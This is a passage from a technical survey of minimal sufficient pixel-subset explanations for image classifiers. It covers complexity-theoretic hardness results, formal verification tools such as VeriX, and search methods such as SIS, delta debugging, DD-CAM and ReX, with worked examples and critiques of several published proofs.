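- NP$^{\text{PP}}$ is defined in the same way, except that the instant answers are to majority questions, such as "Do more than half of the possible fillings keep the label?"

A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. All the results below assume that P and NP differ. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Deciding whether no such assignment exists is co-NP-complete.

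In the ReX paper, Chockler and colleagues prove that merely checking an explanation is co-NP-complete, even with a single masking value. Someone hands over a subset and wants to know whether it is sufficient and subset-minimal. Sufficiency takes one model call, so the difficulty lies entirely in the minimality. Their proof turns any formula $\varphi$ with variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ into a classifier for images of $n$ pixels. A visible pixel makes its variable true and a masked pixel makes it false. The classifier returns the original label when exactly one of two things holds: $\varphi$ is true, or every pixel is visible. In symbols, with $\oplus$ for "one or the other but not both",

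$$O = \varphi \oplus (X_1 \wedge X_2 \wedge \dots \wedge X_n).$$

The candidate explanation is the full image. If no assignment satisfies $\varphi$, the label returns only when every pixel is visible, so no smaller subset passes and the full image is subset-minimal. Conversely, if the full image is subset-minimal, then it passes and no smaller subset does. $\varphi$ is therefore false when all the variables are true and false under every other assignment, so no assignment satisfies it. A fast way to check explanations would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

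The hidden-set classifier is a special case of this construction, in which a single assignment satisfies $\varphi$ and makes ten of 50 variables true. Here the formula is in plain view, and in general that is still not enough to find the set quickly. The result carries over to neural networks because Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, gave a fast way to turn any Boolean circuit into an equivalent network of ReLUs. (A ReLU is a standard network unit that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged.)

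Halpern showed in 2015 that deciding whether something is an actual cause is complete for a different class, DP, which combines an NP condition with a co-NP condition. His result covers causal models in general, where variables can influence one another, and the NP part comes from searching for the right variables to hold fixed. Masking one pixel doesn't change the others, so that search is unnecessary for images and only the co-NP part remains.

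A single-pixel explanation is easy to check. It takes two model calls, one with only that pixel visible and one on the blank image. (The proof in the ReX paper omits the second, on the grounds that a single pixel has no smaller subsets, but the empty set is one.)

A pixel's *responsibility*, the score that ReX approximates, is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or zero if no explanation does. Chockler and colleagues also state that computing it is complete for FP$^{\text{NP}[\log n]}$, the class of quantities that a fast program can compute with a logarithmic number of instant answers to NP questions. For a 224×224 image, binary search would find the size of the smallest sufficient subset with sixteen questions of the form "Is there a sufficient subset of at most $k$ pixels?"

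This reasoning works for the smallest explanation of the whole image, but the proof has a gap when applied to a given pixel. In the four-region toy image, the subset-minimal sufficient sets are A and BD. Region C belongs to ABC, so there is a sufficient set of size three that contains C. But ABC also contains A, so it isn't subset-minimal. No other sufficient set containing C is subset-minimal either, so C's responsibility is zero. The search would also have to check minimality, which is co-NP-complete. The theorem is safest read as a statement about the size of the smallest explanation.

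### Finding the minimum, test by test

How hard it is to find a minimum subset depends on which sufficiency test it has to pass. Bassan, Eliav and Gur give a result for each of the three kinds of test, for ReLU networks with either discrete or continuous inputs.

With a fixed masking value, deciding whether a sufficient subset of at most $k$ pixels exists is NP-complete. The proof is close to the one above. Given a formula $\varphi$, we first check whether setting every variable to true satisfies it. If not, we build a classifier that returns the label if $\varphi$ is true or if every pixel is visible. The full image always gets the label, and a smaller subset gets it only if some assignment satisfies $\varphi$. Deciding whether the smallest sufficient subset is smaller than the whole image therefore decides whether $\varphi$ is satisfiable.

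If the label has to survive every filling, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Barceló, Monet and colleagues had proved this for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks, with black-and-white inputs and two classes. They also showed that checking whether a given subset passes is co-NP-complete for these networks, so each step of the search is itself a hard problem. For a *perceptron*, which compares a single weighted sum with a threshold, both finding the smallest subset and checking a given one are easy. An algorithm can compute how much changing each pixel could lower the sum, keep the pixels with the largest possible drops, and release the rest as long as their combined drop can't push the sum across the threshold. Checking a subset is also easy for decision trees and for binary decision diagrams, a somewhat broader class of models, but finding the minimum for binary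 decision diagrams is NP-complete.

If the label only has to stay the same with a given probability, the problem is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard. Even computing that probability exactly for one subset is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is #P-complete.

| Test | Checking that one subset is sufficient | Finding a minimum | Approximation factor ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
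| One fixed masking value | one model call | NP-complete | $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |
| Every filling | co-NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ |
| Label kept with probability at least $\delta$ | #P-complete to do exactly | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard | $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |

Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, under the plain mask, finding even one subset-minimal set is NP-hard for neural networks and for tree ensembles such as random forests. Their proof uses the same classifier that combines $\varphi$ with the full image. A method that finds a subset-minimal set for this classifier returns the full image exactly when $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable. Of the three notions of smallness, only 1-minimality always takes little computation to reach with this test, because checking it takes one model call per remaining unit.

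### Settling for a subset that is nearly the smallest

The last column of the table concerns methods that guarantee an answer within some factor of the minimum. The exponent $1-\epsilon$ means that no fast method can guarantee a factor of $n^{0.9}$, $n^{0.99}$, or $n$ raised to any other power below 1. Returning the whole image is already within a factor of $n$ of any non-empty minimum, so for the plain mask these theorems rule out nearly every guarantee better than this trivial one. They describe how the factor grows with image size but don't give its value for a particular size.

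The published proof for the plain-mask case has a flaw. Bassan, Eliav and Gur start from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, which is known to be very hard to approximate. But in their construction, the sufficient subset consists of the points outside the clique, and the smallest such subset is much easier to approximate than the largest clique. Suppose a graph has 1,000 points and its largest clique has 500. A method that returns a clique of one point is off by a factor of 500, but the 999 points it leaves out are less than twice the minimum of 500. For classifiers of this kind, a simple method always gets within a factor of two.

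The theorem itself still holds, because padding the earlier construction proves it. Suppose a formula's 100 variables are placed on 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and the classifier returns the label if the formula is true or if all 10,000 pixels are visible. As before, two calls to the classifier rule out the cases where the all-true or all-false assignment satisfies the formula. The smallest subset then has at most 99 pixels if some other assignment satisfies the formula, and is the whole image if none does. A fast method that always came within a factor of 100 of the minimum would return at most 9,900 pixels in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so the size of its answer would show whether the formula is satisfiable. More padding brings the exponent as close to one as desired.

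Bassan, Huang and Katz state a stronger-sounding theorem about neural networks and tree ensembles. It concerns the smallest subset of pixels that keeps a single prediction with probability at least $\delta$ when the masked pixels take their values from a finite dataset. Unless P equals NP, they write, there is "no bounded approximation" for this subset. The theorem holds even if the dataset contains only one image, which makes the test identical to masking with a fixed value.

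Taken literally, this can't be right, because the whole image is always within a factor of $n$ of a non-empty minimum. According to the proof, it is NP-hard to decide whether a sufficient subset exists, but one always does. The proof relies on a result about finding subset-minimal sets, which doesn't directly limit how close to the minimum an answer can get. With padding, the paper's construction does support the conclusion that neither a fixed factor nor a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ is achievable. The companion theorem on contrastive explanations, which are sets of pixels whose change alters the label, doesn't have this problem, because such a set may not exist when only one replacement image is available, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard.

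### Explaining the whole model is easier

Bassan, Huang and Katz set these negative results against positive ones for explanations of a whole model. A whole-model explanation is a single set $S$ of pixel positions that has to serve for every image in a dataset $D$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\Pr_{z \sim D}\left(N(z) = N(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right)\right] \ge \delta.$$

We draw an image $x$, then draw an image $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $S$, and measure how often the two get the same label.

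The left-hand side never falls when $S$ grows, because knowing more positions can't, on average, make the label harder to predict. For a single image, however, fixing another pixel can make its label less likely. For example, if a classifier outputs "yes" when at least one of two on-off pixels is on, a random image with neither pixel fixed gets a "yes" three times out of four. To explain an image in which only the second pixel is on, fixing the first pixel at off lowers this to one in two. In the whole-model case, such drops cancel out in the average, so removing positions one at a time reaches a subset-minimal set in polynomial time for any classifier that is itself fast to run.

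If the pixels are also statistically independent, adding a position to $S$ helps at least as much when $S$ is large as when it is small. This property is called supermodularity, the reverse of *submodularity*, where each addition helps less as $S$ grows. With supermodularity, adding positions greedily comes within a constant factor of the minimum, as long as the dataset stays fixed. For whole-model contrastive sets, the corresponding score is submodular, and the factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of images.

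These guarantees are less useful for photographs than they seem. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the independence assumption fails and the constant-factor result no longer applies. The subset-minimality result doesn't need independence, but its condition can hold trivially. In a dataset of distinct photographs, the exact colours at a few positions are usually enough to tell every photograph from every other, so the only $z$ that agrees with $x$ at those positions is $x$ itself. The resulting "explanation" distinguishes the photographs in the dataset without showing which pixels the classifier uses. Whole-model explanations suit tables of data, where a column means the same thing in every row, much better than they suit pictures in which the object's position varies.

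### What the theorems leave open about photographs

All these hardness results are about the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every network and every image, but their proofs use networks built to encode logical puzzles, which nobody trains a classifier to do. A network trained on photographs may well respond more smoothly, with confidence rising as more of the object appears, and it may have many small sufficient subsets instead of one. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that their limits don't apply directly to the running time of heuristic methods.

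A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a majority vote among the $k$ training examples most similar to it. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a minimum subset of features that preserves the label however the others are filled in is NP-hard for these classifiers too, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to neural networks. With on-off features and $k$ of at least three, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Yet for $k = 1$, they solved NP-hard explanation problems in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. They used general-purpose solvers for integer programming and satisfiability, which are often much faster on practical problems than the worst case suggests.

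There is little evidence that practical methods get close to the minimum on photographs, because the minimum is unknown. Chockler and colleagues describe ReX's explanations as very close to minimal on real images, citing their average size of 3% to 5% of the image. But 4% of a 224×224 image is about 2,000 pixels, and there could be a sufficient subset of 200 that no one has found.

With an image cut into 16 regions, exhaustive testing finds the true minimum in a minute, so one can check a heuristic's answer over the same regions against it. Repeating this for a few hundred images would take a few hours and show how often the heuristic misses the minimum, and by how much. The result might not hold for pixels, since a heuristic can go wrong in far more ways with 50,000 units than with 16. But a method that often misses the minimum with 16 regions would be hard to trust with more.

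### How far exact solvers reach

Researchers in formal verification instead use solvers that can prove a statement about infinitely many inputs at once. This lets them apply the robust test exactly, in the version where each pixel outside the subset can change by at most $\epsilon$.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) goes through the pixels one at a time and builds up a set of released pixels, which are free to vary. For each new pixel, the solver checks whether the label is guaranteed to stay the same when this pixel and all the released ones vary together. If so, the pixel joins the released set. Otherwise, it becomes part of the explanation, and the solver supplies an altered image with a different label as proof. In the paper's nine-pixel illustration, checking the pixels in order releases 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 and leaves 4, 5 and 8 as the explanation.

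One pass is enough because the released set only grows, so a pixel that was unsafe to release early on remains unsafe at the end. The result is subset-minimal, which papers in this line of work call "optimal". It isn't necessarily the smallest possible explanation, and its size depends on the order in which the method visits the pixels. Wu and colleagues choose the order by how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. They note that finding the smallest explanation often takes too much computation for large models and high-dimensional inputs. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, that produces smaller explanations in less time.

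These explanations can look different from masked-image ones. For a handwritten "2", VeriX returned many of the digit's white pixels and some of the black background, because whitening certain background pixels could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". The explanation also depends on $\epsilon$. If no change of size $\epsilon$ can alter the network's label, the method releases every pixel and the explanation is empty. A larger $\epsilon$ then gives a more informative explanation, but the solver has a larger space to cover.

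The proofs take up the computing time. A ReLU is either active or inactive, and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function that a solver can easily handle. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin between the original label's score and the highest score among the other labels. If the bound is positive, the label cannot change. If it isn't, and the verifier has found no counterexample, it picks a ReLU, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, and repeats the process on each. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every ReLU, and finding the explanation requires one such proof for every pixel.

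In practice the verifier has to stop after a time limit. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that optimal robust explanations are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of ReLUs or inputs with more than a few dimensions. In their larger example, a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs classifies 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. When the verifier times out on a pixel, the usual procedure keeps that pixel in the explanation to be safe. The final set is still sufficient, but the timeouts leave it covering too much of the digit image to be informative, and nobody can tell how many of its pixels are needed.

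The FaVeX tool speeds up the proofs by testing pixels in batches and reusing earlier results. It sorts the pixels into three groups: those the verifier has proved can vary without changing the label, those for which it has found a label change, and those it couldn't decide. FaVeX lets the undecided pixels vary in later queries, which makes label changes easier to find. For the handwritten digit, the pixels with a proven label change form a small group that suggests how one digit could turn into another.

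The grouping depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the classifier. In a nine-feature example from a breast cancer dataset, the verifier proved that feature 8 could vary without changing the label while feature 7, which was undecided, stayed fixed. Once feature 7 could vary too, the verifier found that the label could change, and feature 8 was added to the explanation. On a faster machine, the verifier might have decided feature 7 within the time limit, and the result might have been different.

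The digit images have 784 pixels, and a standard 224×224 photograph has 64 times as many. At that size, a search has to either give up the guarantee that its result is minimal or work with a few dozen regions instead of pixels.

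## Removing pixels until the prediction changes

A search can avoid most subsets of pixels by starting from the whole image and removing pixels while the predicted label stays the same. This follows only one path through the subsets, and a single model call confirms that the final set is sufficient. Such methods differ in how they choose which pixels to remove, how many they remove at once and when they stop.

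### One pixel at a time

Carter and colleagues call their version Sufficient Input Subsets, or SIS. It has two stages, the first of which is backward selection:

1. Mask one visible pixel, record the classifier's confidence in the original class, and restore the pixel. Do this for every visible pixel.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose absence left the confidence highest, and put it on top of a stack.
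3. Repeat both steps until no pixel is visible.

The second stage starts from the blank image and restores pixels in the reverse order of their removal. It stops as soon as the confidence reaches the threshold, and the restored pixels are the subset. To find another subset, SIS masks this one and runs both stages again on the remaining pixels.

The result is always 1-minimal. Suppose the second stage stops at ten pixels, having found the first nine insufficient. At one point in the first stage, only these ten pixels were visible, and SIS tried removing each of them. It chose the removal that kept the confidence highest, which left those same nine pixels. Removing any other pixel would have given a confidence no higher, so the other sets of nine are also insufficient.

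With $n$ pixels, the first round takes $n$ calls, the next takes $n-1$, and so on:

$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{2}.$$

The second stage needs no new calls, because the first has already recorded the confidence of every set on the path. A 28×28 image of a digit takes about 308,000 calls, or five minutes at 1,000 calls a second. A 224×224 photograph takes 1.26 billion, or two weeks. A GPU can process the calls within a round in batches, but the 50,176 rounds have to run in order. (ReX gets round this cost by testing random rectangles instead of single pixels.)

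SIS keeps removing pixels until the image is blank, even after the confidence drops below the threshold, because the confidence can recover. Carter and colleagues show this with a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. As SIS removed pixels, the network's confidence fell below 0.7, recovered, and only later fell for good. Stopping at the first drop gives a set of pixels with a confidence of 0.700. The set from the final drop has a confidence of 0.704 and is clearly smaller, and its few strokes make it easier to see what the network responds to.

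Likewise, in the four-region toy image, a search that removes D first and stops at the next failure returns ABC. If it continues and removes B or C, it later finds that A alone is sufficient. If it removes A instead, no later subset passes, and ABC remains the smallest passing set on its path. A full sweep can therefore find smaller passing sets than a search that stops early, but it still explores only one path.

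### A hundred pixels at a time

SIS is too slow for ImageNet photographs because finding one subset in a 299×299 image takes about four billion calls to the network. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, therefore replaced the trial removals with a gradient. One backward pass through the network estimates, for every pixel at once, how the confidence would change if that pixel began to fade into the masking value. Their method, Batched Gradient SIS, masks the 100 pixels with the highest estimates, since masking these should reduce the confidence least, and then computes a new gradient. After 895 rounds the whole image is masked, and the method restores the batches in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

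This made the search practical, with a batch of 32 images taking one to two minutes. It also makes the method grey-box, because the search needs the network's gradients.

The subsets are still guaranteed to be sufficient, because the method checks the confidence of the masked image before it stops, but they are no longer guaranteed to be 1-minimal. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may not accurately predict the effect of masking a pixel, which is a large change. It also treats pixels separately, so two pixels that duplicate each other can both look dispensable and be removed in the same block. Because the method restores whole blocks, up to 99 of the last 100 pixels it restores may be unnecessary.

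A final trimming pass, which the published algorithm doesn't include, would remove some of this excess. The average ImageNet subset in the study had about 8,200 pixels, so trying to remove each one once would take as many calls, or about eight seconds.

### The overinterpretation study

The faster method was part of a study of what Carter and colleagues call overinterpretation, in which parts of an image that mean nothing to a person give a classifier strong evidence for a class. They applied the original SIS to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with a threshold of 0.99. For ImageNet, they applied Batched Gradient SIS to the Inception v3 network, with a threshold of 0.9.

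The CIFAR-10 subsets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image (22 to 26 pixels), depending on the network. On ImageNet the average was 9.1%, ranging from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". In one image of a pizza, the subset was mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, it was sky.

These sizes depend partly on how each network scales its confidence. When Carter and colleagues recalibrated the networks so that confidence matched accuracy more closely, VGG16's average subset grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image. Only 23 test images still reached a confidence of 0.99, down from 9,048.

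Carter and colleagues next examined whether such sparse pixels carry real information. In every CIFAR-10 image, they kept the 5% of pixels (51 per image) that had survived backward selection longest and masked the rest. They tested the original networks on these images and trained new networks on them. For comparison, they trained others on 51 random pixels per image.

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5%, original network | Selected 5%, new network | Random 5%, new network |
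|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks' accuracy on the selected pixels is not very informative, because backward selection keeps the pixels that preserve a network's own prediction. The new networks' accuracy is more informative, and Carter and colleagues conclude from it that the sparse pixels are valid statistical signals in the dataset.

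However, the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal the label whatever their colours are, because the first network's predictions determined which pixels remained in both the training and test images. A ResNet20 trained on whole images reached 92.5% accuracy, but one trained on the pixels selected with ResNet18 reached 94.9%, which is strong evidence that this happens. A twentieth of an image can't contain more information about the object than the whole image, so the improvement must come from the selection. The ResNet20 also almost exactly matched ResNet18's own accuracy on those pixels.

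The random pixels don't have this problem, and they still gave about 50% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 reached 71.4% on the selected tenth of each image and 64.5% on a random tenth, while the original network reached 77.2% on whole images. A tenth of such an image has about as many pixels as a 95×95 thumbnail, so it's not surprising that a network can learn from it.

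Four people classified 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. Their accuracy was 19% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40% with 30% visible and 68% with half visible. People score about 94% on whole CIFAR-10 images.

People were only a little worse at classifying the 5% subsets than networks that had played no part in selecting them. The ResNet18 used to select one set of these subsets classified 94.8% of them correctly. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% correctly, while ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. The subsets therefore depend heavily on the particular trained network used to select them. In the earlier SIS paper, Carter and colleagues had likewise found that subsets from one digit classifier were typically insufficient for another.

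The ImageNet subsets were concentrated along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds, but the search method may be partly responsible. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version also favoured the edges, even when it removed only one pixel per round, and its heat maps differed from those of the original SIS. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom border because many removals left the confidence exactly equal and the software always broke such ties in the same way. With random tie-breaking, the cluster moved towards the centre.

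Carter and colleagues correctly reply that every subset passes the test, whichever algorithm found it. But a network may make the same prediction from a strip of background alone and still rely on the object when both are visible.

Subset size was also related to accuracy. Each network's subsets were larger on average for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, even though the network was less confident about the misclassified images and should have needed more pixels for them. Averaging the outputs of several networks increased both accuracy and subset size. Dropping a random 20% of the pixels in training and testing also increased both for images with added noise or blur, where accuracy rose by five to six points, but accuracy on clean images fell by one to three points. Carter and colleagues treat larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation because people recognise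 more in them, but people would recognise more in almost any larger set of pixels.

Some of these findings may also reflect the masking bias that Jain and colleagues measured two years later. Backward selection always moves to the masked picture with the highest confidence, so it may well exploit the network's odd responses to masks. Carter and colleagues did find similar-looking subsets for one vision transformer, but they masked its pixels instead of deleting tokens.

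### Delta debugging

SIS takes the same number of calls to find a subset of five pixels as a subset of five thousand. Delta debugging, the algorithm from software testing that introduced 1-minimality, can be much quicker because it tries to discard large blocks first. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, used it to shrink inputs that crash a program. For images, "still crashes" becomes "still gets the label":

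1. Split the units into two halves and test each half alone. If one keeps the label, discard the other and start again.
2. If neither does, split the units into smaller blocks. Test each block alone, then test its complement, which is everything except that block. Whenever a test keeps the label, continue with the units that were visible in it.
3. If every test fails, halve the blocks and repeat.
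4. Stop when each block is a single unit and removing any of them loses the label.

The last step makes the result 1-minimal. The number of calls to the classifier depends on how it behaves. If one pixel is enough to keep the label, and so is every set containing that pixel, the algorithm becomes a binary search and takes at most $2\log_2 n$ calls, or about 31 for a 224×224 image.

Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, derives the worst case in two phases. In the first, every test fails until the blocks are single units, which takes up to $4n$ calls. In the second, only the last complement in each round succeeds, so a round costs two calls per unit and removes just one unit:

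$$4n + 2(n-1) + 2(n-2) + \dots + 2 = n^2 + 3n.$$

For a 224×224 image this comes to 2.5 billion calls, twice as many as SIS takes.

Zeller's examples fall between these extremes. In one, an 896-line web page crashed a browser, and the algorithm reduced it to a single line in 57 tests. In another, a million random characters crashed a text-processing tool. The algorithm cut them to 2,122 in 494 tests, but then needed more than 10,000 additional tests to remove another character. Most of the reduction can come early, while reaching 1-minimality takes most of the tests. Someone with a limited number of model calls could therefore stop early and report a subset that is sufficient but not 1-minimal.

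The algorithm also repeats tests. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) traces it on an eight-statement program, where 12 of the 28 tests repeat earlier ones. Storing the results avoids running the same test twice. If the test is monotone, the search can also skip any subset of a set that has already failed, and Cleve and Zeller note that this makes the number of tests linear at worst.

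Real programs are not always monotone, so Tao and Xue use the tests run so far to estimate how close a program is to being monotone, and skip such sets more often when the estimate is high. This cut processing time by 59% compared with an established tool. Their experiments were on programs, and on an image classifier the same shortcut could miss small subsets. In the toy image, AB fails, so a search that assumed monotonicity would never test A.

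### Removing feature maps and tokens

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to units inside the network. The units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer in a convolutional network, or the patch tokens entering the final block in a vision transformer. DD-CAM removes a unit by setting it to zero. It runs the first part of the network once, stores the result and repeats only the last part for each test, so each test takes less computation than a full model call.

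Their version tests only complements and goes back to two halves after every successful removal. Khadka and colleagues illustrate it with eight units, of which only 2 and 4 are needed for the label. Following the algorithm gives these calls:

| Call | Units kept | Label holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | no |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | yes |
| 3 | 3, 4 | no |
| 4 | 1, 2 | no |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | yes |
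| 6 | 4 | no |
| 7 | 2, 3 | no |
| 8 | 3, 4 | no |
| 9 | 2, 4 | yes |
| 10 | 4 | no |
| 11 | 2 | no |

Delta debugging takes 11 calls here, compared with 256 to test every subset. Storing results would reduce the 11 to nine, since calls 8 and 10 repeat calls 3 and 6. But trying to remove each unit once, in order, would find the same answer in eight calls. Delta debugging is worth using when there are hundreds of units and most of them can be removed in large blocks.

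Testing only complements can also lead to a larger result. On the toy image, the original algorithm tries AB and CD, then single regions, and finds A on the third call. DD-CAM's version tries CD and AB, then finds that BCD keeps the label, so it discards A and ends with BD, which is twice as large as A.

DD-CAM turns the remaining units into a heat map. It weights each unit's map by how far the class score drops without it, adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The units are sufficient for the label, but the highlighted pixels may not be, because each value in a late feature map depends on a large area of the image. A further problem with the transformer version is that it never masks the *class token*, an extra token that the network uses to predict the label. By the final block, this token already contains information from the whole image, so the label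 may stay the same with very few patch tokens, or possibly none.

Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other heat-map methods on 2,000 ImageNet images and eight networks. They divided the networks into three groups and used six measures of heat-map quality, and DD-CAM came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Some of the margins were small. One measure, average drop, is the loss of confidence when the network receives only what the heat map highlights, so lower is better:

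| Networks | DD-CAM | Grad-CAM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, one final layer | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.151 (Recipro-CAM) |
| Convolutional, several final layers | 0.161 | 0.191 | 0.168 (Score-CAM) |
| Vision transformers | 0.083 | 0.785 | 0.138 (Recipro-CAM) |

For the first group, DD-CAM took about 64 times as long as Grad-CAM for this modest improvement. Its larger lead on transformers is more impressive, although several rival methods did so badly there that they are weak competition. The results don't include the number of units left, which would show how much delta debugging had removed.

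On 1,000 chest X-rays, Khadka and colleagues compared the highlighted areas with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease. The usual overlap score is the shared area divided by the total area that either covers. DD-CAM scored 0.263, against 0.181 for the next-best method. It covered 69% of the boxed area, but less than a third of what it highlighted lay inside the boxes. As with the brain scans, we can't tell from the overlap whether the network used those areas.

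### What a single pass can miss

Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut for networks such as ResNet-50, in which a single layer turns the feature maps into class scores. Because each feature map adds a fixed amount to each score regardless of the others, they argue that one test per map is enough. DD-CAM therefore goes through the maps once and removes those it can without changing the prediction. They state that the result is 1-minimal, as with full delta debugging.

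A small example shows that this is wrong. Suppose four units contribute 1, 1, 1 and −2.5, and the label holds as long as the sum of the visible units is positive. The full sum is 0.5.

| Unit tested | Sum without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First (1) | −0.5 | keep |
| Second (1) | −0.5 | keep |
| Third (1) | −0.5 | keep |
| Fourth (−2.5) | 3 | remove |

The pass keeps the first three units. Their sum is 3, so removing any one or two of them would now leave the label unchanged. The units' contributions are independent, as the argument requires, but whether removing a unit changes the label depends on the total, which changed when the pass removed the fourth unit.

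Negative contributions are normal in these networks because some feature maps are evidence for a different class. DD-CAM's subsets for ResNet-50 and similar networks are therefore sufficient but may contain unnecessary units, and the published results don't show how often this happens.

A single pass is reliable when the test is monotone, because a unit that can't be removed early in the pass can't be removed later either. VeriX needs only one pass for the same reason. If the test isn't monotone, the pass can be repeated until no more units can be removed. In the example, this takes eight calls and leaves one unit. SIS also finds a single unit, in ten calls, because it removes the −2.5 first.

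With more than two classes, repeated passes may still leave far too much. Suppose a label has two rivals, and three units contribute the following amounts to its lead over each:

| Units kept | Lead over first rival | Lead over second rival |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 3 | −1.5 |
| A and C | −1.5 | 3 |
| B and C | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |

All three units together keep the label, and removing any one of them loses it, so the set is 1-minimal. But A alone also keeps the label, with a larger lead than the full set. B and C each favour one of the rivals, and their effects cancel out only when both are present. SIS can also miss that A is enough on its own. If the leads are converted to probabilities in the standard way and the threshold is 0.45, SIS removes A first, because that lowers the confidence least at that step, and then returns all three units.

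## Ranking pixels by repeated random partitioning

ReX avoids the billion model calls that backward selection takes on a standard photograph by starting with large rectangles and cutting up only those that help to keep the label. Chockler and colleagues designed it as a black-box method. With default settings, it works as follows:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on the combinations of these rectangles, masking the rest of the image each time.
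3. Give each rectangle a responsibility score, which is higher if the rectangle needs fewer others to keep the label.
4. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label, cut its rectangles into four and repeat. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels, when all four pieces have the same responsibility, or when no combination of them keeps the label.
5. Do all this from 20 random starting partitions and average the scores of each pixel.
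6. Starting from a fully masked image, restore pixels in order of their average score until the label returns.

The code always uses four pieces. Their combinations usually fit into a single GPU batch, and repeated partitioning makes up for the first pieces being coarse.

### One partition by hand

Suppose a 224×224 photograph shows a tall object near its right edge, and the random cuts fall 124 pixels from the left and 90 from the top. The top-right rectangle then has 9,000 pixels and the bottom-right one 13,400. There are 16 combinations of rectangles. The full image keeps the label by definition, and we assume that the blank one doesn't, so 14 calls remain. Say they come out like this:

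| Rectangles shown | Label returns | Label does not return |
|---|---|---|
| One | | all four |
| Two | top right with bottom right | the other five pairs |
| Three | both right-hand rectangles with either left-hand one | the other two |

As with pixels, a rectangle's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. The only explanation here is the right-hand pair, so each rectangle in that pair gets 1/2 and the left-hand rectangles get 0. The top-left rectangle belongs to a combination of three that keeps the label, but the other two keep the label without it.

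Exact responsibility is intractable to compute for 50,000 pixels but easy for four rectangles, because the 14 calls provide all the information needed. In the four-region toy image from earlier sections, region A has responsibility 1, B and D have 1/2 each, and C has 0.

The paper's pseudocode doesn't follow this definition. For each rectangle, it takes the masked images that keep the label and leave that rectangle visible, finds the smallest number $k$ of rectangles masked in any of them, and sets the responsibility to $1/(k+1)$. The full image keeps the label with nothing masked, so $k$ would be 0 and every rectangle would get 1. The formula resembles an older definition, used by Chockler, Kroening and Sun in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2021), where $k$ is the number of other regions that have to be masked before the given region becomes indispensable. Under that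 definition, two rectangles that are needed together get 1 each, and two that are each enough alone get 1/2, which is the reverse of the current rule. The newer paper's example gives 1/2 each to two rectangles that are needed together, so a reimplementation of ReX should follow the definition rather than the pseudocode.

Next, ReX refines the right-hand pair. It keeps the bottom-right rectangle fully visible while it tests pieces of the top-right one, because if the bottom-right rectangle were masked, the label would disappear whichever pieces of the top-right one ReX showed. It then swaps their roles. A rectangle gets no additional responsibility while it is kept fully visible.

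### From rectangles to a ranking

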